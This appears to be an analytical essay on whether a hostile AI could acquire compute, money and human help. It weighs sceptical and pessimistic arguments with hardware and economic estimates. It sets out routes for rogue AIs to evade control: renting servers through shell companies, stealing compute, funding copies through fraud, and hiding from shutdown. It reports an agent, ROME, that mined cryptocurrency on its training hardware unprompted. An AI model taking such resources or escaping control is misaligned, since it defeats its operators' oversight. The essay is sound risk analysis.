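# Whether a hostile AI would have the resources and access to do harm, and what military AI changes

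## The claim that a hostile AI would lack the means to do harm

Some researchers and company leaders believe that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently subdue it. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee divides their argument into three steps: people will build AI systems more intelligent than themselves, those systems will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use that power well. Doubters outside the AI industry mostly attack the first step, while many people inside it accept the first two and work on the third. Lee thinks the second step is the weakest.

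The second step concerns means, which can be examined separately from motives. The question is how much harm a hostile AI could do if it began with no money, factories, staff or weapons. A hostile AI here is a system that acts towards a harmful end, whether the end is its own or a person supplied it. Disagreement over this question has little to do with values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that guests who differ over existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Evidence can, at least in principle, change views of that kind.

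In this debate, "an AI" can mean a model, a running copy of one, or an agent. A model is produced by training and consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. The hardware is mostly accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as the GPUs in data centres. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) strictly separates the model from its deployment. Memory, permissions and resources belong to the deployment, so the same weights can be harmless in an isolated test environment and have serious effects elsewhere.

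### Lee's argument

Lee first made his case in May 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He grants his opponents a great deal. He sees no reason to doubt that computers will eventually match people at cognitive tasks and perhaps pass them, and he finds it "entirely plausible" that millions of copies could then speed up AI research itself. His quarrel is with what comes next. As numbered premises, it runs like this:

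1. Harm on a world scale takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence.
2. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, would start with none of these.
3. It could not gather them quickly or secretly, or keep control of what other people built on its behalf.
4. So its reach is small, as long as people stay in control of the physical world.

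Lee supports the first premise with a thought experiment. A time machine sends a modern human back 100,000 years, near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even if he is an expert on modern weapons, he will starve, or the Neanderthals will kill him, long before he can make a gun. Human intelligence gave people power mainly by letting them form larger societies with more specialists, and a modern specialist depends on tools that depend on other tools, through many layers.

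Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Very little of Bob's advantage comes from his own abilities. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability.

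These examples are good evidence for premise 1 but much weaker evidence for premise 2, because the world around the time traveller contains nothing he can use. An AI would start up in Bob's world, where factories, banks and delivery firms are already running. Grace recognizes this, and her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She thinks their power would then depend on what she calls affordances, the things a society lets someone do, such as hold a job or draw a wage. People may choose to grant AI systems few of them.

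Lee's other illustration concerns premise 3. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, and the Manhattan Project that followed spent billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. Lee argues that a superintelligent AI with an idea for a weapon would also need help to build it, and that the helpers would probably end up in charge of it. In his later review he adds Enrico Fermi and the codebreaker Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the war but gained no significant political power.

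The Szilard story can also be read as an example of persuasion making up for a lack of resources. Szilard owned nothing that the project needed, yet a bomb existed six years after his letter because he had persuaded people who did have the resources. He never got control over its use. That would be a serious obstacle for an AI that had to command the weapon, but a smaller one for an AI whose aim required only that the weapon exist or that somebody set it off.

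The rest of Lee's support for premise 3 concerns speed and secrecy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate, suggested that an AI might take over using self-replicating nanotechnology. Lee does not know whether such machines are possible. If they are, he expects the first ones to require many engineers, a lot of capital and big laboratories, much as a chip factory does now, and he thinks a disembodied AI would struggle to arrange all that in secret. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 reply to sceptics, argues that an AI could do without such exotic technology, because fairly straightforward advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough. This answers the objection about nanotechnology, but hardware such as drones would still have to be manufactured.

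### Owning a resource and having access to it

Premise 2 conflates owning resources (computing power, money, labour, materials, machines) with having access to them, which is the ability to direct something one does not own. A hired driver and a thief, for example, both have the use of a truck they do not own. Access comes through permission, payment, persuasion or intrusion.

The premise is close to right about ownership. Grace expects that AI systems will generally not receive wages and that their owners will receive the proceeds of their work. An AI in that position would build up no wealth, however valuable its work. Lee notes that chess players start with equal pieces and a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would face governments and corporations that already hold nearly everything.

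The premise is much weaker when applied to access. An AI system that a company deploys starts with access to whatever the company connects it to. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with Lee that cognitive ability does not automatically confer physical or political power, and that a system needs some channel to the outside world. But their list of channels includes software tools, organisational workflows and any person who acts on the system's output. They add that containment can fail without any technical escape, because operators grant broad access when it makes a system more useful. Even the distinction between access and ownership is sometimes unclear. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats an agent's acquisition of cryptocurrency as "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources", because people exchange it so easily for goods and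 services.

Access is easier to lose than ownership, and a defender of Lee should emphasize this. The owner can withdraw permission, and a hired worker can quit. An administrator can let an AI read a database without letting it change the data. Such restrictions do work, but only while somebody keeps enforcing them, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress.

Lee has answers on two of the four routes. On persuasion, he argues that people trust old friends over strangers and that conversation in person persuades better than a phone call or an email. An AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone. It might trick some gullible people into sending money, but it would need co-conspirators who would help for months or years and keep the plan secret from those closest to them. That seems right about conspirators, but it has little bearing on employees, who often do part of a project for pay without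 knowing what the whole is for. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had hacked a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange could hire people.

Lee asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important recent cyberattacks on physical facilities and found the list reassuring. He writes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not an existential threat. Together, those increases would raise total damage a thousandfold, which seems too much to call a nuisance, though he may still be right that it falls well short of ending civilisation.

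### Three outcomes that need different means

How much an AI would have to control depends on what it is supposed to bring about, which people tend to leave vague. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. To judge what means an AI would need, it helps to separate three outcomes.

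An AI could cause serious but limited harm, such as a long blackout, a large theft or a lethal attack on one city, with brief access to one system or a few people. It would not have to keep control of anything afterwards. Premise 1 is about harm on a world scale, so it does not apply to this case. Most of Lee's essay argues against a takeover of the world, but its closing line concludes more broadly that a hostile AI would find it hard "to do too much damage". The essay's argument supports the narrower claim about takeover much better.

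Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future, with or without mass death. To cause it, an AI would need influence that lasts and survives attempts to undo it, which is much harder to secure than a few hours inside a power company's network. But the AI would not have to replace human labour, because people would still be alive to mine ore and repair cables. Disempowerment could also happen without an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which organisations hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until the institutions through which people might take the decisions back no longer work. On that path, people supply the resources themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation alone as disempowerment, since people may keep the means to reverse it.

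The most demanding outcome is an extinction that the AI itself survives. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how he and two colleagues tried to work out whether AI could manage to kill everyone. They began from the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. They ended by thinking it very hard but not impossible, and by naming four things an AI would need:

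- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

Extinction would take far more than mass death. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

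Lee relies mainly on the fourth item. He finds it conceivable that an AI could trick someone into synthesising a virus in an existing laboratory, and he grants for the sake of argument that the virus could kill everyone. But he objects that nobody would then be left to run the data centres. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would the AI. (In a later debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee both accept that AI today may depend on tens of millions of people.) With this objection, Lee gives up premise 2 and relies instead on the AI's need for people to keep it running. His argument is strong for an AI that has to outlive its victims, but it does not apply to one whose goal does not require its own survival, such as an AI following the instructions of a suicidal cult. Vermeer's analysis partly addresses that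 case, because even after society began to collapse, someone or something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

In the scenario of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the outcomes happen in sequence. Humanity first loses control as AI-run robots take over the economy, profitably and with wide approval, and the killing comes later. On this view, automating the economy is the hard part. An AI on this path would not need to gather resources quickly, so that part of premise 3 fails. Lee responds that gradual scenarios would take decades, leaving people plenty of time to change course. This is a forecast about whether people would notice and act, rather than a claim about what an AI lacks at the start.

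### The barriers between capability and irreversible harm

Sienicki and Sienicki offer the most systematic account of what stands in the way. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c is cognitive capability, a autonomy, r access to resources, d the authority that people have delegated to it, k its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η the surrounding environment and controls. They give F no particular form, so the formula is really a list. It is still a useful one. Lee is right that intelligence is only one entry. But a system of modest intelligence can become highly consequential if it has a critical job, and not every entry has to be present.

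They then go through six barriers that would have to fail on one illustrative path to catastrophe:

1. Technical alignment: the system's behaviour departs from what its designers intended.
2. Evaluation: tests miss the danger, or decision-makers override the results.
3. Containment: the system has some channel through which it can cause large effects.
4. Governance: companies and regulators let the deployment go ahead.
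5. Intervention: nobody stops the harm in time.
6. Preservation and recovery: the survivors cannot keep or rebuild what they need.

A path to harm can skip some of these barriers. When a person deliberately misuses an AI, for example, alignment may not fail, because the system does what its user asks. One also cannot treat the barriers as independent, since the same institutions and infrastructure may support several of them. Lee's argument is mostly about the third barrier. That barrier blocks many paths at once if it holds, but if operators have already opened the channel, preventing harm depends on the other barriers.

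The last barrier separates a catastrophe from a permanent loss. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be any of the permanent endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki recognise: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all of those endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent and the chance of then avoiding every endpoint were 90 percent, the first term would be 1 percent. The second term covers endpoints reached without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, and an argument about who holds the weapons does little to lower it. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities. Their framework shows which probabilities an argument about means has to lower, but it doesn't establish how well the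 barriers would hold.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky gave a general answer to premise 2 before Lee wrote, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He supposes that AI systems are coordinating against humanity, for whatever reason, and asks whether they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that each AI can do what a skilled person can do from a computer, not that it is superintelligent, and he estimates that there would be several hundred million copies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would worry about that, even though the attackers have no bodies on Earth.

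Such AIs could buy the resources they lacked. They might earn money by research or by trading on financial markets, sign contracts digitally, and rent servers by posing as ordinary customers, since a cloud provider rarely needs to see anyone in person. Karnofsky also imagines them recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so what he calls an "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people and the authorities would have trouble spotting it. AIs could also find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and use its machines while appearing to do their assigned work. People might even give AIs control of physical equipment themselves, because businesses and armed forces would by then have AI systems operating vehicles, robots and drones.

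He thinks cautious deployment would not remove the problem. Even if people ran only a few human-level AIs, a single one could break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, find a few helpers, start earning money and grow from there. He describes the unused computing power in such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

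The reply refutes the simplest version of the sceptic's claim, that software without arms and legs cannot hurt anyone. It does less to show that a hostile AI would succeed. Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative, and they require several steps to go right in a row, with a chance of discovery at each. They also depend on AIs siding with one another. Lee expects rival companies to have models nearly as good within months and people to turn to those models for help, so he sees the contest as one between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI". Karnofsky had considered this kind of balance of power and thought it would not help if the AIs collectively wanted something other than what people want, and neither he nor Lee can settle whether they would.

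A reader commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* put the sceptical position more concisely than Lee does, arguing that if people really keep control of the dangerous equipment (the robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories), no scenario can reach the step where the AI kills everyone. The argument depends on people keeping that control, and Lee himself allows an exception. He counts among the most plausible existential risks from AI a "literal Skynet scenario", named after the military computer in the *Terminator* films, in which people build more and more automated drones and other killer robots, and the control systems go rogue or somebody hacks them. An armed force would already have bought the weapons, found the people to maintain them and connected them to the software, so the AI would not need to acquire anything more and Premise 2 would be false from the start.

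## Computing power: what an AI needs in order to run

An AI system can act only while powered hardware is running its weights, which are otherwise an inert file. Computing power is therefore the one resource a hostile AI supposedly lacks that it could never do without. But any AI that is acting already has some, so it can't be literally true that it starts with no hardware. The important questions are how much hardware it needs, who owns that hardware and how quickly the owner can take it back.

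### How much hardware a model takes

A server can run a model only if its memory can hold the weights. The amount follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the bits per parameter set how precisely the server stores each one. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers often train a model at 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits before putting it to work, which saves a lot of memory and usually costs little in quality. For a model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits, the sum is

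1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB.

Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory. A typical server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 GB, so the model fits with 140 GB to spare. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 2,000 GB and therefore four such servers.

Both models and chip memory have grown since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 1,500 GB and needs three of the older servers. But accelerators of Nvidia's B300 generation, on the market since 2025, hold up to 288 GB each, so one current server with eight of them holds about 2,300 GB, which is enough for the model. Even an older server draws about ten kilowatts at full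 load, roughly the average use of eight American homes.

It can also run many copies at once, and each further copy takes far fewer resources than the first because all the copies share one set of weights. The server loads the weights once, and each further copy adds only the working memory that records its own task so far. If that record took 2 GB, to use an invented figure, the 140 GB left over in the first example would have room for 70 copies. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step the chips can fetch the weights from memory once and use them for every copy's next token.

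Either memory or arithmetic may limit how many copies of an AI can run. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 110 billion operations per token, but memory still has to hold all 1.1 trillion parameters. Long tasks take up more memory because each copy's record keeps growing, so fewer copies fit. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as by raw speed. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, world capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting only operations per second would miss more than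 half of the growth.

### How many copies could run at once

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a single division. In a footnote to his Cold Takes post, he assumes that it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy of it. The computing power that went into training could then supply

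10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

of running time. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which would be over a thousand times the staff of Google and somewhere between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing transformative AI might require, and he supposed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. He thought a later date would only make the number larger.

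The reasoning behind the division still holds. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and much the same hardware can do both, so a company that has just trained a model can run a very large number of copies.

Karnofsky's estimate that each copy needs 100 trillion operations a second to run also holds up fairly well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, and that a person thinks at a pace equivalent to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. A copy working at that pace would need at most 5 trillion operations a second, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. But models often use more tokens than a person would. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million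 tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Doing that work in an hour would take about 3 to 170 trillion operations a second, a range that includes Karnofsky's figure.

The training figure of 10³⁰ operations is still far out of reach. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models in autumn 2025 was equivalent to 480,000 H100s, which could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take more than 270 years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. After another fourfold increase, the operations would still take nearly 70 years.

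A copy also can't yet do everything a remote worker can. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The best models did well on coding and data analysis, but none reliably met Epoch's standards, and they were weakest on tasks that called for broad judgment. A hostile AI would presumably find some of its work easy and some very hard for the same reasons.

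The number of copies that could run today is therefore much smaller than Karnofsky's figure, but still large. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided that by the number of tokens that would match one person's working day. The result is about 80 million workers or between 2.4 and 24 million, depending on how one counts a person's tokens. Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's computing power by Karnofsky's figure for running one copy gives about 1.2 million copies, and dividing it by the estimated computing power of a human brain gives about 100,000. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*, had expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 to run in parallel.

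These estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, so no single one is reliable. But even 100,000 copies would be a very large workforce, able to work day and night. More importantly, every estimate counts the copies that could run on all of one company's serving hardware. A hostile AI would have a workforce of that size only if it could direct all of those machines, or if all the copies had the same harmful aim and were free to act on it.

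Electricity also limits how many copies could run. At the efficiency Epoch assumed for OpenAI, running 300 million of Karnofsky's copies at once would take about 125 million H100s, more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI had. Those chips and their servers would draw about 160 gigawatts, roughly a third of average electricity use in the United States. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would lower this figure, but running that many copies would still require power stations, which are hard to hide.

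### The developer's own machines

The easiest hardware for an AI to use is what it already runs on. Its developer buys the chips, pays for the power and starts new copies whenever they are useful, so the AI does not have to acquire anything. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. That growth increases how many copies of a model run, whatever the model's aims.

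This access is also the easiest to lose. The company decides how many copies run and which tasks they get, and it can replace the model or stop it. The location of the hardware also makes it easier to control. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so two governments have authority over most of it. A data centre cannot move and depends on a grid connection, and its operator controls any backup generators.

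Karnofsky accepts much of this. If AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity, he writes, people could shut down or attack the few areas where most of the servers are and drastically cut the number of copies. In his scenario, the AIs therefore need a separate headquarters. He doubts that being able to shut down the servers would be enough, because he expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run.

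Switching machines off is also difficult because customers are using them. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day in autumn 2025. A company that suspected a few thousand copies of doing something wrong would want to stop only those copies, so it would have to know which ones they were. Stopping every copy would be much simpler technically, but it would cut off every customer because of a suspicion. The switch is most useful to an owner who has good monitoring or is frightened enough to accept that disruption.

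### Renting

To run anywhere else, an AI would need a copy of its weights and a server to put them on. It could rent the server if it or a human helper could pay, though whether a copy could earn enough to cover the rent is a separate question.

Computing power is in short supply. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. According to an episode of the podcast SuperDataScience, teams that have not reserved capacity cannot rely on getting H100s on demand from the three largest cloud companies. More money does not fix the shortage quickly, because it has physical causes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* lists factories, electrical transformers, chips and cables among them.

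Scarcity is a much greater obstacle to renting ten thousand servers than to renting one. Much of the world's AI computing power still belongs to users other than the large companies, as Epoch AI points out, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the new capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. Nobody would notice one more small customer in a market of that size. A very large customer would have to outbid companies that signed their contracts long before, and it would probably attract attention. Outsiders already track the biggest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, and for what.

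An AI could make itself harder to find by spreading its copies across many providers under different names, keeping only a small presence with each. It would not have to split a model across distant sites, because one server can hold a whole set of copies. Each provider could still close the AI's account as soon as a payment failed or a complaint arrived.

### Using machines without permission

The remaining option is to use hardware without the owner's agreement, and this has already happened on a small scale. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an agent built to carry out software tasks, which its developers were training on servers in Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first treated it as a conventional incident, such as a faulty setting or an intruder.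 But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the developers checked the alert times against their training records, the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code.

The agent had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from its own training and raised the developers' costs. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks did not require it. ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The developers describe what happened as a side effect of letting an agent use tools during this kind of training.

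The case is evidence against the idea that an AI would take resources only if told to, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could build up resources towards some end. The developers' account gives no figure for what the agent mined and no sign that it had a use for the proceeds. The agent took computing power from machines it was already running on, and a fairly ordinary security product detected this. But the developers first looked for a misconfiguration or a human attacker, and traced the traffic to their own model only after repeated alerts.

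In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment inside those companies, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR also found the agents noticeably weaker at strategic judgment and stealth than at engineering, which fits this conclusion because sustaining a deployment takes more than the engineering skill needed to start it. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and its evidence is now nine months old, so the findings should not reassure anyone about later models.

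The more computing power an AI steals, the more likely the owner is to notice, because idle machines become busy and paid work slows down. An AI that wants to stay hidden can therefore steal only a modest amount. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get around this by keeping a large population in a fairly small space, possibly underground, or by dividing it among several sites and hiding on other people's hardware at some of them. Given the calculations above, a single hidden site seems implausible for anything like his hundreds of millions of copies, at least with present chips, but much more plausible for a few thousand.

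How much protection an AI's need for computing power gives depends on the harm. Causing a blackout or carrying out a large theft might require only a few servers for a few days, so a shutdown the following week would come too late. To gain lasting control, an AI would have to keep many machines running while their owners, the power companies and eventually governments tried to shut them down.

### What freely downloadable models change

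So far the developer has been part of the defence, because it holds the weights, watches the copies and can withdraw the model. Most of this protection is lost with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have saved. Users can also modify the model and remove its guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A person with harmful plans, or an AI that wanted to run elsewhere, would not have to steal the weights, though either might still have to steal the use of a server.

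How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best model's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag has shown no clear trend, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for the original Kimi K3.

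The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, which matters more here because breaking into computers is one way of getting hardware. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. The best closed models of March and April had scored between 157 and 165, and by October the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own evaluations to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The two estimates agree reasonably well, and because they come from different tests, the slightly higher figure in October does not mean the gap had widened.

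The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* used data from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because public questions, or ones very like them, end up in training data. Raschka also points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

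If a developer controls a dangerous ability by guarding the model's weights and monitoring its copies, it has perhaps three to ten months before a model with similar ability is available to anyone who can find a server for it. People can use that time, for instance, to repair the weaknesses that the closed model found. Lee imagined humans relying on the second-best AI against a rogue AI that was the best in the world, but against an open-weight model, humans would have the better AI. These advantages help less against harms that an older model is already capable of causing.

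Anyone who gets a model's weights for free still needs hardware to run them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot had the weights, the staff and paying customers, but not enough machines to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe.

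## Money, and the people it can hire or persuade

An AI running outside its developer's data centres has to steal computing power, find a sponsor to pay for it, or earn the money itself.

### When a copy pays for itself

A copy funds itself if its net income per hour is higher than its running cost per hour. When customers pay by the job, the condition is

p × w ÷ h − f > c

where p is the share of jobs the copy does well enough for the customer to pay, w the price of a job, h the hours each attempt takes, f any other expenses per hour, such as fees and refunds, and c the hourly cost of running the copy.

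Suppose ten copies of an AI share a server that rents for $20 an hour, so each copy costs $2 an hour to run. If a copy earns $3 an hour after other expenses, it gains $1 an hour, or $8,760 in a year of working continuously. That is half the $17,520 needed to run a second copy for a year.

The second copy would earn money too, so it would need support only until its first customers paid. If that took a month, the new copy would need about $1,460 to start, which the first copy could save in two months. If every copy did the same, one copy would become 64 within a year. In practice, they would probably run short of customers or attract attention well before start-up money limited their growth. Whether the margin is above zero therefore matters more than its exact size.

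The margin depends heavily on how often the copy succeeds. In the table, customers pay $6 for each hour of successful work and nothing for failures, and there are no other expenses.

| Share of jobs that succeed | Yearly result at $2 an hour | Yearly result at $0.15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$4,380 | $11,800 |
| 33⅓% | $0 | $16,200 |
| 50% | $8,760 | $24,900 |
| 75% | $21,900 | $38,100 |

The last column shows a 13-fold fall in running costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by that much a year on average. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when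 a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

The strongest models are still expensive to run. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one set of benchmarks, or about $35 an hour. An agent paying Anthropic that rate would need a well-paid job to break even, and Anthropic could close its account. An AI running its own weights on a rented server would pay only for the server, so $2 an hour is more plausible for a cheaper open-weight model than for the best model on the market.

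Falling prices help less than the table suggests, because they reduce an AI's income as well as its costs. A customer who can rent the same ability from a cloud company for 15 cents an hour has little reason to pay a stranger $6. Competition should push down the price of any work that a common model can do, towards the cost of running the model. To make a profit, an AI would have to offer something its competitors did not, such as greater skill or a good reputation, or make money illegally.

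### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR, the evaluation organisation, examined the illegal route in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The models it discusses are long out of date, but the paper is still a useful worked example of how an AI might use income to acquire hardware and run a large number of copies of itself.

METR assumed that rogue agents took 5 percent of the market for one common kind of online fraud, which would bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They would then have to use the money to get hardware without being legal entities. METR thought they could probably get past basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. It estimated that gaming chips made up about a tenth of the world's computing power for running AI. At $2 an hour per copy, as in the earlier example, each $100 million a year would keep about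 5,700 copies running.

The copies would also have to avoid being shut down. METR consulted specialists and concluded that agents could probably hide most of a scattered network of small computing sites if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. It found no decisive barrier at any step.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. METR worked out what would follow if agents captured a twentieth of a criminal market, but did not show that they could take that share from experienced human criminals while banks and police responded. The conclusion also assumes that the agents would act competently, but the agents METR studied in 2026 were relatively weak at stealth.

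METR nevertheless gave this threat a lower priority because it doubted that replication would be an important part of the harm. The decision had little to do with feasibility. A rogue AI might do enormous damage without making many copies of itself, for instance by compromising military systems or helping people develop biological weapons. METR still thought some of the underlying abilities, such as adapting without human help, were worth measuring.

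### What AI systems have earned in tests

Anthropic tried the legal route on a very small scale in *Project Vend*. For about a month in spring 2025, it and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model, named Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by text, while people stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts.

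A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the business mostly stopped losing money. Claudius was still easy to mislead, and it once proposed hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Both phases were also unusually favourable to the model, because Anthropic provided the starting money, the premises and a building full of curious customers, all of which an AI on its own would have to find.

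The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring p in the formula. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, across 23 kinds of work. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In the first round, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Those agents are all more than a year old now, so the figure is weak evidence of current ability.

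An agent could still meet the self-funding condition with a low success rate. A 2.5 percent chance of earning about $630 is worth roughly $16 per attempt, so if each attempt cost $4, the agent would make a profit despite failing 39 times out of 40. But clients leave reviews, and platforms remove sellers who keep delivering unusable work, so reputation could limit cheap agents more than computing costs do.

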